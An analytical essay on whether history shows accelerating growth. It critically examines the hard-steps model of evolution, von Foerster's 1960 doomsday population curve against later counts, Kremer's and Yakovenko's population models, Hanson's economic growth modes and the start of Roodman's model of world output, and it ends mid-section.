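If a very unlikely event happens within a window of time, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment in it. So n hard steps that all happen within the window behave like n points placed at random on a line, which divide it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, regardless of how hard each step is.

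In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) illustrates this by imagining someone with one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error.

| Lock | Expected hours to pick | Average hours when all five open in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

The average time left over is also 0.24 hours. Lock 5 is ten times harder than lock 4, but in the rare successful cases they take equally long on average. An observer who sees only successes can't tell how hard the late steps were, so the pace of evolution on Earth is a poor guide to how fast such a process usually runs.

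Dividing the time used so far by the time remaining also gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. Carter first assumed the Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years and got one or two steps. He later used an estimate of about one billion years and got four to eight. Hanson's blog post *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* uses an estimate of 1.75 to 3.25 billion years and gets one or two again.

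Under Carter's model, the major steps in evolution should be roughly evenly spaced, whereas under the argument from acceleration the gaps between them should shrink. The fossil record can support either pattern, depending on which events the compiler counts. Carter's preferred six steps are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, eukaryotes, sex, animals and human civilisation, at intervals of about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. Panov put nine revolutions between the Cambrian explosion and farming, a period in which Carter has none.

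Supporters of hard steps have also used even spacing to choose the steps. Hanson proposed searching the fossil record for roughly equally spaced innovations. Carter noted that two of the Earth's four eons are about twice as long as the others and suggested assigning two steps to each of the longer eons. Even spacing can't independently confirm the model if it was used to select the steps. It would be weak evidence anyway, because the gaps can vary widely under the model. In Hanson's version, the standard deviation of a gap is at least 76% of its average length.

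### Were the steps hard?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examined the five most popular candidates for hard steps: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. They are more regular than expected under Hanson's version of the model, although with so few gaps this could be chance.

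The main evidence that these steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. Earlier or parallel cases may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice. The first lineage to make a breakthrough may also have filled the niche and kept out later ones, or changed the environment so that the step couldn't happen again, as when oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

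If the steps were fairly easy, something else must explain why humans arrived so late. Mills and colleagues point to the slow change of the Earth's surface, and on their view humans appeared soon after the environment allowed them to. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history, which probably ruled out eukaryotes and animals. Humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history had passed.

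In 2007 Carter had suggested that the rise of oxygen was itself a consequence of biological steps, perhaps hard ones, in which case the delay doesn't make our arrival any more likely. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) keeps the hard-steps model and treats a fixed delay as a cut in the time available for the steps. Having less time changes the estimated number of hard steps, but doesn't show that there were none.

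Mills and colleagues accept that a geological version of the hard-steps model would still hold if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, and they don't claim to have refuted the model. Their case against treating uniqueness as proof of improbability is strong, but the evidence that the steps were easy is still limited. Both accounts explain the dates of the biological milestones without the self-accelerating process that Kurzweil and Panov extend from the first cells to modern technology. The hard-steps model attributes the dates to luck and the fact that someone is here to look back, while Mills and colleagues attribute them largely to how fast the planet's surface changed.

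Observations of other planets could help decide between them. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers should find few oxygen-rich atmospheres, even if simpler life is common.

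## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

World population is a fairer test of acceleration than any list of milestones because it doesn't require choosing which events were great, provided the old figures are good enough. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population for dates from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve became infinite in November 2026. The three, who all worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, took their estimates from encyclopedias, almanacs, a League of Nations yearbook and a few demographers, and left out any they suspected of being copies.

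### Why more people might mean faster growth

Most population models of the time were logistic, in which crowding slowed growth. These models had predicted human population poorly. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others forecast a series of ceilings, and world population passed them all.

Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that crowding limits fruit flies in a milk bottle, which can only compete. People can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is playing a single game against nature. A larger population may then cope better with hazards and live better, so it grows faster. They made the growth rate depend on a power of the population:

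dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k) × N

Here N is the number of people, t is the date in years, and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)ᵏ

where t₀ is the singularity date and K is another constant. The best fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, and the estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half of the time left.

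The margin of 5.5 years understates the uncertainty, because a later date with a larger exponent can fit almost as well. *End of the world in 2026?* finds a reasonable match with a date of 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* uses a more elaborate curve with oscillations and gets 2052 ± 10. Later studies of the simple formula reported exponents from 0.7 to 1, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025).

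Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards. It gave about 200,000 people a million years ago, which isn't absurd, but it put the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the 2026 date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, that would be an important difference from the milestone lists, which give a new date in every century because they run up to the present.

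### How seriously they meant it

The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who makes this point and adds that the paper's margin of error rules out such precision. Some early readers missed the humour or chose to ignore it. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* credited von Foerster with "earnest and scholarly equations".

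Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the 1960 paper with von Foerster. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed behaviour was hopeless and that people should limit population growth before finite resources did. The end of the 1960 paper supports this account by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

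Cohen objects that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, whose last page discusses that choice. Von Foerster and his coauthors expected getting people to have fewer children to be extraordinarily difficult, and the measures they mentioned were laws and taxes on large families.

### A projection or a forecast?

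*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961. The demographer Ansley Coale was among the critics, and von Foerster and colleagues replied at length. Part of the dispute was over method, because demographers worked from fertility and mortality, while the Illinois group thought that people's ability to communicate, and so to enlarge their resources, explained the long-run pattern better.

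Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the whole exchange, including von Foerster and colleagues' reply of April 1962, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, made a clear projection when he calculated that at the current rate of increase there would be about 15 billion people by 2050. A different total in 2050 wouldn't refute this, because the rate may change. Official demographers preferred to publish projections, which left users responsible for treating them as forecasts.

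The 1960 paper makes both a conditional claim and a forecast. According to its subtitle, population approaches infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". But the text also states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Almost no evidence could count against the conditional claim, so only the forecast is worth checking.

### The formula against the count

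For September 1976, t₀ − t is 50.2 years. That raised to the power 0.99 is 48.3, and 179 billion divided by 48.3 is 3.7 billion people. Keyfitz wrote at the time that the world was just passing four billion. The table shows the same calculation for other dates. The 2005 count comes from *Population Equation* (Dahl, 2005), the 2023 count from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), and the last count from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

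| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| September 1976 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| July 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Start of 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| September 2005 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Mid-2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| October 2026 | About 1,900 | 8.3 |

World population matched or exceeded the formula's predictions for over thirty years. The mathematician James Serrin checked the formula in *Science* in 1975 (*Is "Doomsday" on Target?*), and the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby checked it again in 1987 (*World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*). In 1994, halfway between the forecast's publication and its doomsday, Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still showed population ahead, though the lead had almost vanished. Few population forecasts have done so well for so long. Now that the date has passed, the formula no longer gives a meaningful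 number.

Writers disagree about when the formula failed. Korotayev dates the departure to the early 1970s, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* to the late 1970s, the historian Alan MacEachern (in Gibbs's article) to about 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?* to about 2000. Nearly all of these dates can be right, because some refer to the growth rate and others to the number of people. The formula's growth rate is 0.99/(t₀ − t), or 1.5% a year in 1960 and 2% in 1977. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by the late 1970s. So the mechanism had stopped working by the time of Serrin's check or soon after, and population stayed above the forecast for nearly twenty more years only because it had earlier grown faster than predicted.

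Population had to leave the hyperbola at some point for biological reasons. In 2007 the curve required growth of 5% a year, about as high as the birth rate has been in the fastest-growing countries, so every country would have needed that birth rate and no deaths. But population left the hyperbola three decades earlier, when the curve required growth of only 2%, so this limit doesn't explain the timing. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* finds that poverty, violence and disease seem not to have checked global growth at all, and that only a spreading decline in fertility has slowed it. By 2026 world fertility was probably below replacement, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026).

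### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues said little about how a larger population would grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave a full explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that land is fixed, so with unchanged technology, more people means less output per person. He also assumed, following Malthus, that whenever income rises above subsistence, the population grows until income falls back to that level. Better technology then increases the population rather than income per person, so population size reflects the level of technology.

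The last assumption is about ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone else can use the invention without using it up. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast. In symbols, with Y for output, A for technology, p for population, g for inventiveness per person and α for a constant between 0 and 1:

Y = Apᵅ

growth rate of A = gp

Output per person is A/p¹⁻ᵅ. For this to stay at subsistence, A has to grow (1 − α) times as fast as p, and so

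growth rate of p = gp/(1 − α)

This is von Foerster's equation with an exponent of exactly 1. Kremer tested it on estimates of world population going back to one million BC, by regressing the growth rate in each period on the population at its start. With growth in per cent a year and population in billions, he got

growth = −0.0023 + 0.524 × population

with an R² of 0.92. Each extra billion people went with about half a percentage point of extra growth. That slope corresponds to a K of 1.9 × 10¹¹, close to the 1.79 × 10¹¹ of 1960.

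The fit is weaker evidence about the distant past than "one million BC" suggests. World population was below one billion until about 1800, so on an axis that runs to five billion, the points for earlier periods crowd into one corner. The slope comes almost entirely from the last two centuries. A line through the modern points would look much the same if Stone Age growth had been three times faster or slower, as long as it was close to zero.

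Kremer's other test avoids this weakness. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the inhabited world into separate regions. If these regions started with similar technology, the larger ones should have had more inventors, advanced faster and ended up more densely populated. In about 1500, just as contact resumed, Eurasia and Africa together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4, and Australia and Tasmania about 0.03 each. The people of tiny Flinders Island, between Australia and Tasmania, had died out thousands of years earlier.

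The order is almost exactly as predicted, with only Australia and Tasmania tied. The ranking also seems fairly robust. Kremer's figure for the Americas assumes about 14 million inhabitants, and many scholars prefer something like 50 million, but even that gives only 1.3 people per square kilometre. However, there are only five regions, and they differ in more than size. Eurasia had wheat, rice, horses and oxen, and much of Australia is desert. Someone who thinks crops and climate explain population density would have predicted a similar ranking.

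Kremer knew that the simple relation had already broken down. For the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, the regression predicts growth of 2.8% a year, but actual growth was about 1.7%. For today's 8.3 billion it predicts 4.3%, but actual growth is below 1%. In his fuller model, rising income leads people to have more children while they are poor, but fewer once their income passes some level. Once technology grows faster than population, better technology makes people richer instead of more numerous, so population is no longer a measure of technology.

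The model's link from income to births therefore failed after the 1960s. The other half of the model, in which more people produce more ideas, could still be true, so later writers applied it to world output. But anyone who had argued from the population curve alone, without asking what kept it going, would have been wrongly confident that population growth would keep accelerating.

### How much anyone knows about old populations

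Kremer took most of his figures from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. China counted its people around the time of Christ, and Rome counted its citizens. Most of Africa, the Americas and much of Asia have no comparable counts until many centuries later, so a world total for the year 1 combines a few counts with many guesses.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane criticized the use of the atlas. He found that many of its estimates are little more than guesses and take no account of research since 1978. He also pointed out that McEvedy and Jones often inferred the size of a population from their view of its economy. For Kremer's purposes this is worse than ordinary error, because if they gave a region more people because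 they thought it more advanced, they partly built a link between population and technology into the data. They also rounded heavily, so the errors do not average out like random noise.

Interpolation makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. If a compiler estimates 200 million people in the year 1 and 400 million in 1500, then fills in every century between by assuming steady growth, the table has sixteen rows based on only two estimates. Compilers also reuse each other's figures. The HYDE database, the source for most modern charts of population before 1800, drew on McEvedy and Jones, so a new fit to HYDE isn't an independent check on Kremer.

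The 1960 formula shows how far such errors can move the predicted date. It gives a population of 95 million for the year 0. Its typical misfit is only 7%, so the estimate that von Foerster and colleagues used must have been fairly close to that. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gives roughly 300 million instead, and reports that the next doubling, to 600 million, took more than 1,600 years. On a simple hyperbola, the time from the end of a doubling to the singularity equals the time the doubling took, so those two numbers alone would put the singularity at about 3200 rather than 2026.

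No plausible revision of the ancient figures would undo the acceleration that Huebner's numbers imply, but some revisions could change the shape of the curve before 1700.

### Yakovenko's refit

The physicist Victor Yakovenko went back to the 1960 claim with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, using HYDE for the period before 1800. He found that no single hyperbola describes the whole series. Up to about 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 1,900 years. After that it drew gradually ahead of the exponential, and Yakovenko describes the whole stretch to 1700 with one equation:

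dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The first term gives ordinary exponential growth, with T = 2,800 years. The second is the hyperbolic term, which matters only once the population is large, and a larger C makes it weaker. From about 1700 he needs new constants in the same equation. C falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, so a given number of people adds about four times as much growth as before.

| Data fitted | Curve | Singularity date |
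|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Exponential | None |
| 10,000 BCE–1700 | Exponential, turning hyperbolic | 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Hyperbolic | 2030 |
| Year 0–1950s (von Foerster and colleagues) | Hyperbolic | 2027 |

The date depends mostly on which centuries the analyst includes. Fitting Yakovenko's equation to his figures up to 1700 gives a date eleven centuries away from von Foerster's, whereas the 1960 paper claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years. The fourfold jump is also a problem for Kremer's model, which keeps inventiveness per person constant. Something other than population size seems to have changed around 1700.

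Yakovenko thinks the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels caused the jump, and shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. This is weaker support than it sounds, because any two quantities that rise slowly and then steeply together will give roughly a straight line when plotted against each other. In 1700 hardly anyone outside Britain relied on coal, yet population was about to rise quickly in China as well. Some of the jump may also be an artifact of the data, because the estimates get much better at about the same time.

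His hyperbola also fits the data less closely than it appears to on his graph. He plots 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line but squeezes recent, large populations into the bottom of the graph. His curve gives 3.5 billion people for 1960, when there were three billion, and 8.5 billion for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion. He dates the slowdown to after 2000, but by these figures the population was already below his curve in 1960.

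To avoid an infinite population, Yakovenko bends the curve into a symmetrical peak, with a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. He argues that the growth process can't speed up further once its timescale is as short as a human life. The 2030 date depends partly on his choice of curve, because he reports that peaks in 2040 and 2050 also fit the data up to 2000 well enough and are ruled out only when the bend has to match later years. DeGeurin's figure of 8.3 billion is already above the predicted maximum, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

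## Hanson's eras of economic growth

Once richer people began to have fewer children, world population stopped being a good measure of technology, so later writers turned to world output. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divided two million years of output into a few eras, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over so long a span.

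In the fit Hanson prefers, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. Growth within each era is exponential, so output never becomes infinite. The acceleration comes from the jumps between eras, and Hanson forecasts that another jump may come within a century.

These figures come from the May 2000 revision, as do those below unless another text is named. Hanson issued a newer version that October.

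### The 54 points

Most of the data come from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which multiplies Kremer's population figures by income per person. The income figures from 1820 onwards are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that this relation had always held and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth.

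By this method, income per person only doubled between one million BC and 1800, from $92 to $195, while population rose 7,200-fold. The output series before 1800 is therefore little more than Kremer's population series in other units, and it has the same weaknesses.

De Long also adjusted for new kinds of goods. He judged that about three quarters of modern spending goes on things that didn't exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in income since then by four. He called this step somewhat arbitrary and also published the series without it. Hanson used the adjusted series.

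Hanson also replaced De Long's three estimates for dates before 10,000 BC, which came from forty-year-old speculation, with two newer ones. These are 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC, which he entered at 750,000 BC. With four million people in 10,000 BC, they give doubling times of about 221,000 and 247,000 years, which looks like steady growth. With De Long's figures, the doubling time falls from 233,000 years to about 58,000. The newer estimates may well be better, but the genetic study behind them found only that it could not reject exponential growth. Steady growth in the hunting era is therefore an assumption, though it is consistent with the three data points Hanson used.

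### Two ways to combine the modes

Hanson's simpler model adds the modes together:

Y = A₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Here Y is world output, t is the date, d is a mode's doubling time, and A is its size at date zero. Every mode grows throughout, but a fast one starts so small that it has no visible effect until it catches up with the slower ones. Hanson used four modes because three gave a visibly worse fit.

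The fourth was hard to interpret. It doubles every 58 years and seems to be there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. Hanson therefore tried a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which combines two modes x and y like this:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum of the modes. When a is very large, only the bigger mode counts, so the economy switches abruptly from one to the other. When a is close to 0, the growth rate changes slowly from the old mode's rate to the new one's.

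| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, CES | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted value of *a* is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson finds both plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied better tools.

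The low value for industry means that industry overtakes farming only in 2020, so most of the twentieth-century economy, including its factories, awkwardly counts as part of the "farming" mode. No one had observed the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years because, Hanson said, it was still in the middle of a long transition. In a passage that Treder (2005) quotes in *Next Big Thing*, Hanson says industry grows about sixty times as fast as farming using the observed doubling time and 150 times as fast using the fitted one.

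### Modes against a single hyperbola

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES form. The best single hyperbola had an error of 10% and became infinite in 2004.

These percentages look too small to be the curves' typical errors. Between 400 BCE and 350 CE, De Long's output figures rise by only 12%, while Hanson's farming mode rises by more than 75%. Hanson fitted the curves by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of output, and the percentages are probably averages of those squared errors. If so, the typical error is about 13% for the modes and 32% for the hyperbola.

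The modes also have more constants to adjust. The sum has eight, a size and a doubling time for each of four modes. The CES form also has eight, because it drops one mode and adds two values of a. A hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. The 54 points are not independent either. Hanson found that output swings above and below his curves in waves of roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring points tend to fall on the same side of the curve. But a standard penalty for five extra constants would not close the gap in fit even if the series were worth only twenty independent points.

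The eras fit the data better than this particular hyperbola. That doesn't rule out continuous acceleration, because a smooth curve with no allowance for random shocks is easy to outperform, and Roodman's later model of world output includes such shocks. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reads De Long's unadjusted figures as continuous acceleration that has fallen well behind its trend in the last half-century.

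### From past jumps to the next one

To forecast the doubling time of the next growth mode, Hanson measured how many times faster each mode grew than the one before. He assumed the next speedup would resemble one of these, so he divided the current doubling time by each. To get one more speedup, he added an era of animal brain growth before hunting, with a doubling time of 34 million years.

| Past jump | Speed-up, CES | Next doubling time | Speed-up, sum | Next doubling time |
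|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 150-fold | 2.1 weeks | 150-fold | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 250-fold | 1.3 weeks | 270-fold | 0.05 years |
| Farming to unnamed | – | – | 15-fold | 1 year |
| To industry | 140-fold | 2.3 weeks | 4-fold | 4 years |

Hanson calls the CES result "remarkably precise". The range is narrow, but three numbers can easily lie close together by chance. If jumps, measured in halvings of the doubling time, follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for the next era's doubling time based on the three CES jumps runs from three and a half days to nearly seven weeks. Without the brain era, there are only two jumps, and the interval runs from about an hour and a half to seven years. Seven years is slightly slower than the industrial mode, so two jumps are not enough to establish that the next era would be faster.

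That calculation assumes the CES form, which the data barely favour. Its total squared error is only 8.5% lower than that of the plain sum, which gives answers that differ from one another by a factor of about eighty. Most of the apparent precision comes from the CES form representing the gradual change since 1700 as one large jump instead of two smaller ones.

To date the next transition, Hanson assumed that each era multiplies output by a similar factor. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. In the CES fit, it had already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry, so by this rule the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If industry instead lasts for sixteen doublings, as the brain era did, the date is 2072. Hanson also counted only the growth of the dominant mode, which gives 2067, 2075 or, with the brain era, 2120. Fitting a plain sum instead of the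 CES form gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The same 54 points therefore give dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on the method.

### How the forecasts have done

Hanson ran a hold-out test by fitting both forms to the data up to 1900 and forecasting growth to 2000.

| | Growth in output, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|
| Sum, fitted to 1900 | 35-fold |
| CES, fitted to 1900 | 22-fold |
| De Long's adjusted series | 37-fold |
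| De Long's unadjusted series | 19-fold |

The sum of exponentials did very well. The CES form's main error was to date the takeover by industry to about 2060 instead of 2020, although its doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, was close to the one in the later fit. Hanson concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

The 37-fold rise that Hanson used as the true figure includes De Long's allowance for new goods. Without that allowance, the rise is 19-fold. The allowance also steepened the nineteenth-century data to which Hanson fitted the curves, so one can't simply compare his forecasts with the 19-fold figure. But their close match with the 37-fold figure partly reflects De Long's assumption about new goods.

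A more important limit is that industry was well under way by 1900. The test shows that the model could follow a transition that had already started, whereas the forecast is about one that hasn't. A fairer test would put the forecaster in 1700, knowing only about the change from hunting to farming. Using Hanson's CES figures, they would have expected the next mode to double output about every four years, which is a reasonable guess. But if they assumed that farming had to produce as many doublings as hunting did, they would have expected the new mode to arrive in about 3200.

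Growth since 2000 provides a test that Hanson couldn't have influenced. In the CES fit, the doubling time should have shortened from about 14 years in 2000 to 12 in 2026, which means growth of nearly 6% a year. The plain sum implies a steady 4.7%. World output has actually grown at about 3% a year, and De Long's allowance for new goods would add only about 0.7 points. Growth was already slowing before 2000 in De Long's adjusted figures, where the doubling time lengthens from about 12 years in the 1960s to 17 in the 1990s, while in the CES fit it shortens from 17 to 14. This counts against the idea of an unfinished transition to a doubling time of six years, and so against using six years as the starting figure for the forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, but not against the broader picture of separate eras.

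### Do brains belong in the series?

The data for the brain era come from the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled roughly every 70 million years after the Cambrian explosion, and brain size relative to body size doubled every 50 million. Together these give a doubling time of 34 million years for the largest brain. Hanson admits this isn't obviously growth in output. He includes it because an economy could not start until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

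That is a reason to think that brains had to come first, but not that their growth rate belongs in the same sample. The speed-up from brains to hunting compares growth in the size of the largest brains with growth in the number of people. Other measures of biological progress would be equally justified and could give different results. Sharov's functional genomes double in size about every 340 million years, and using them would make the jump to hunting about 1,500-fold and the next doubling time a day and a half. The brain trend also follows only the largest brain in each period, as Sharov's follows only the largest functional genome, so it doesn't show how brains in general changed.

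The choice of eras matters most for the date. By Hanson's main rule, the two earlier human eras imply that the transition is overdue, and including the brain era moves it to the later twenty-first century. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a restatement for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum, he called the brain era very speculative but still used its sixteen doublings to estimate a date of around 2075. He also suggested an even earlier era, defined by the growth of the universe.

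### Why Hanson takes the pattern seriously

To explain the jumps, Hanson proposed that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Before then, fast-growing activities exist on a small scale and usually slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy. Very rarely, one transforms the economy and sets its growth rate. He saw a possible sign of this in science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He thought this weakly suggested that industry's real novelty was a network of specialists sharing knowledge.

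The *IEEE Spectrum* article adds a reason to expect steady growth between jumps. The world economy has so many interacting parts that an advance in any one of them barely changes the total. Hanson says that farming and industry changed the basic growth rate, while fire, writing and computers did not. He argues that only something that affects nearly everything could change it again. His candidate is machines that can replace human labour, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. This argument doesn't depend on the fitted curves and could be right even if the past jumps have no common pattern.

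Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time has changed a good deal, although no new transition has occurred. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. By May 2000 he preferred a figure of about two weeks, and in a later abstract he wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days. The *IEEE Spectrum* version gives a range of a week to a month, based on speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but that calculation gives three weeks to three months.

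### The replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, criticized the choice of reference class in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Forecasting from similar cases works for students' homework, he argued, because there are many past assignments and the next one resembles them as much as they resemble each other. Hanson's eras (animal brains, hunters, farmers and factories) are few and very different. People can also choose other reference classes for the same event. Yudkowsky would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and he called disputes over which class to use "reference class tennis".

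Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to say he treated this one projection as final, since he had spent far more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments. He argued that forecasts based on simple, widely understood features of the historical record tend to be better grounded than long chains of reasoning about how a new technology would work. In *Parsing The Parable* he says that he had not presented his comparison as the only or the best one, and that both kinds of reasoning are usually about equally valuable.

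In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky also objects that a trend can continue while the forces behind it stay the same, but Hanson extends his series across changes in those forces without fully explaining why the earlier jumps were alike. Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the sequence stopped. Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, which is a much weaker claim than a doubling time given to a tenth of a week.

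Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, doubts that there is a sequence. He sees only two transitions in human history and suspects that calling them "phase shifts" makes people believe in a law that produces them. The forecaster Ege Erdil replied that a forecast needs some model, and that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either. Erdil is right that a forecast of steady growth also rests on an assumption, but this is not evidence for another jump.

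In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, sees no strong reason to expect a pattern in the timing or speed of growth modes, but finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. He also notes that it implies much the same outcome as continuous acceleration. Even if output in a new mode doubled only every two years, it would grow about a millionfold in forty years, and Hanson expects growth to run into physical limits within a few decades of such a mode beginning.

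## Roodman's model of world output and Garfinkel's objections

Hanson split economic history into eras of steady growth. The rival view is that a single process has been accelerating all along, and Roodman's model is the most careful statistical treatment of that view. In the model, the growth of world output depends on its current level. Random shocks, such as a plague or an early invention, raise or lower output and so affect all later growth.

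### The equation

With Y for world output, the model is

dY = (sY¹⁺ᴮ + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y¹⁺ᴮ) dW

The bracket gives the expected change in output over a short time dt. The constant s reflects how much output people reinvest and how well the investment works, and a negative δ represents depreciation. In the last term, dW is a random step and σ sets the size of the shocks.

Dividing by Y gives an expected growth rate of sYᴮ + δ, so B measures how strongly the level of output affects its growth rate. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth is superexponential, and output becomes infinite at a finite date unless depreciation or negative random shocks prevent it.

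Roodman's preferred data start in 10,000 BCE, when four million people living on $400 a year produced a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, and end with $73.6 trillion in 2019. He combined McEvedy and Jones's population figures with Maddison's incomes, and left out De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods because the variety and quality of goods had also improved before 1800. His estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold. AI Impacts reads De Long's figures as showing a steeper relation, in which the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to output, so B is about 1.

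In a plain-language account of the work, Roodman shows why higher output might lead to faster growth in this way. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units instead of one, rising from two to six. Output is then six times six, or 36, so it grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

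The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this because it assumes that labour and technology grow at fixed rates for reasons outside the model. Roodman argues that economists put steady growth into such models instead of deriving it. But his own result also depends on the assumption that more output leads to more of every input, including people.

### Why nearly every run explodes

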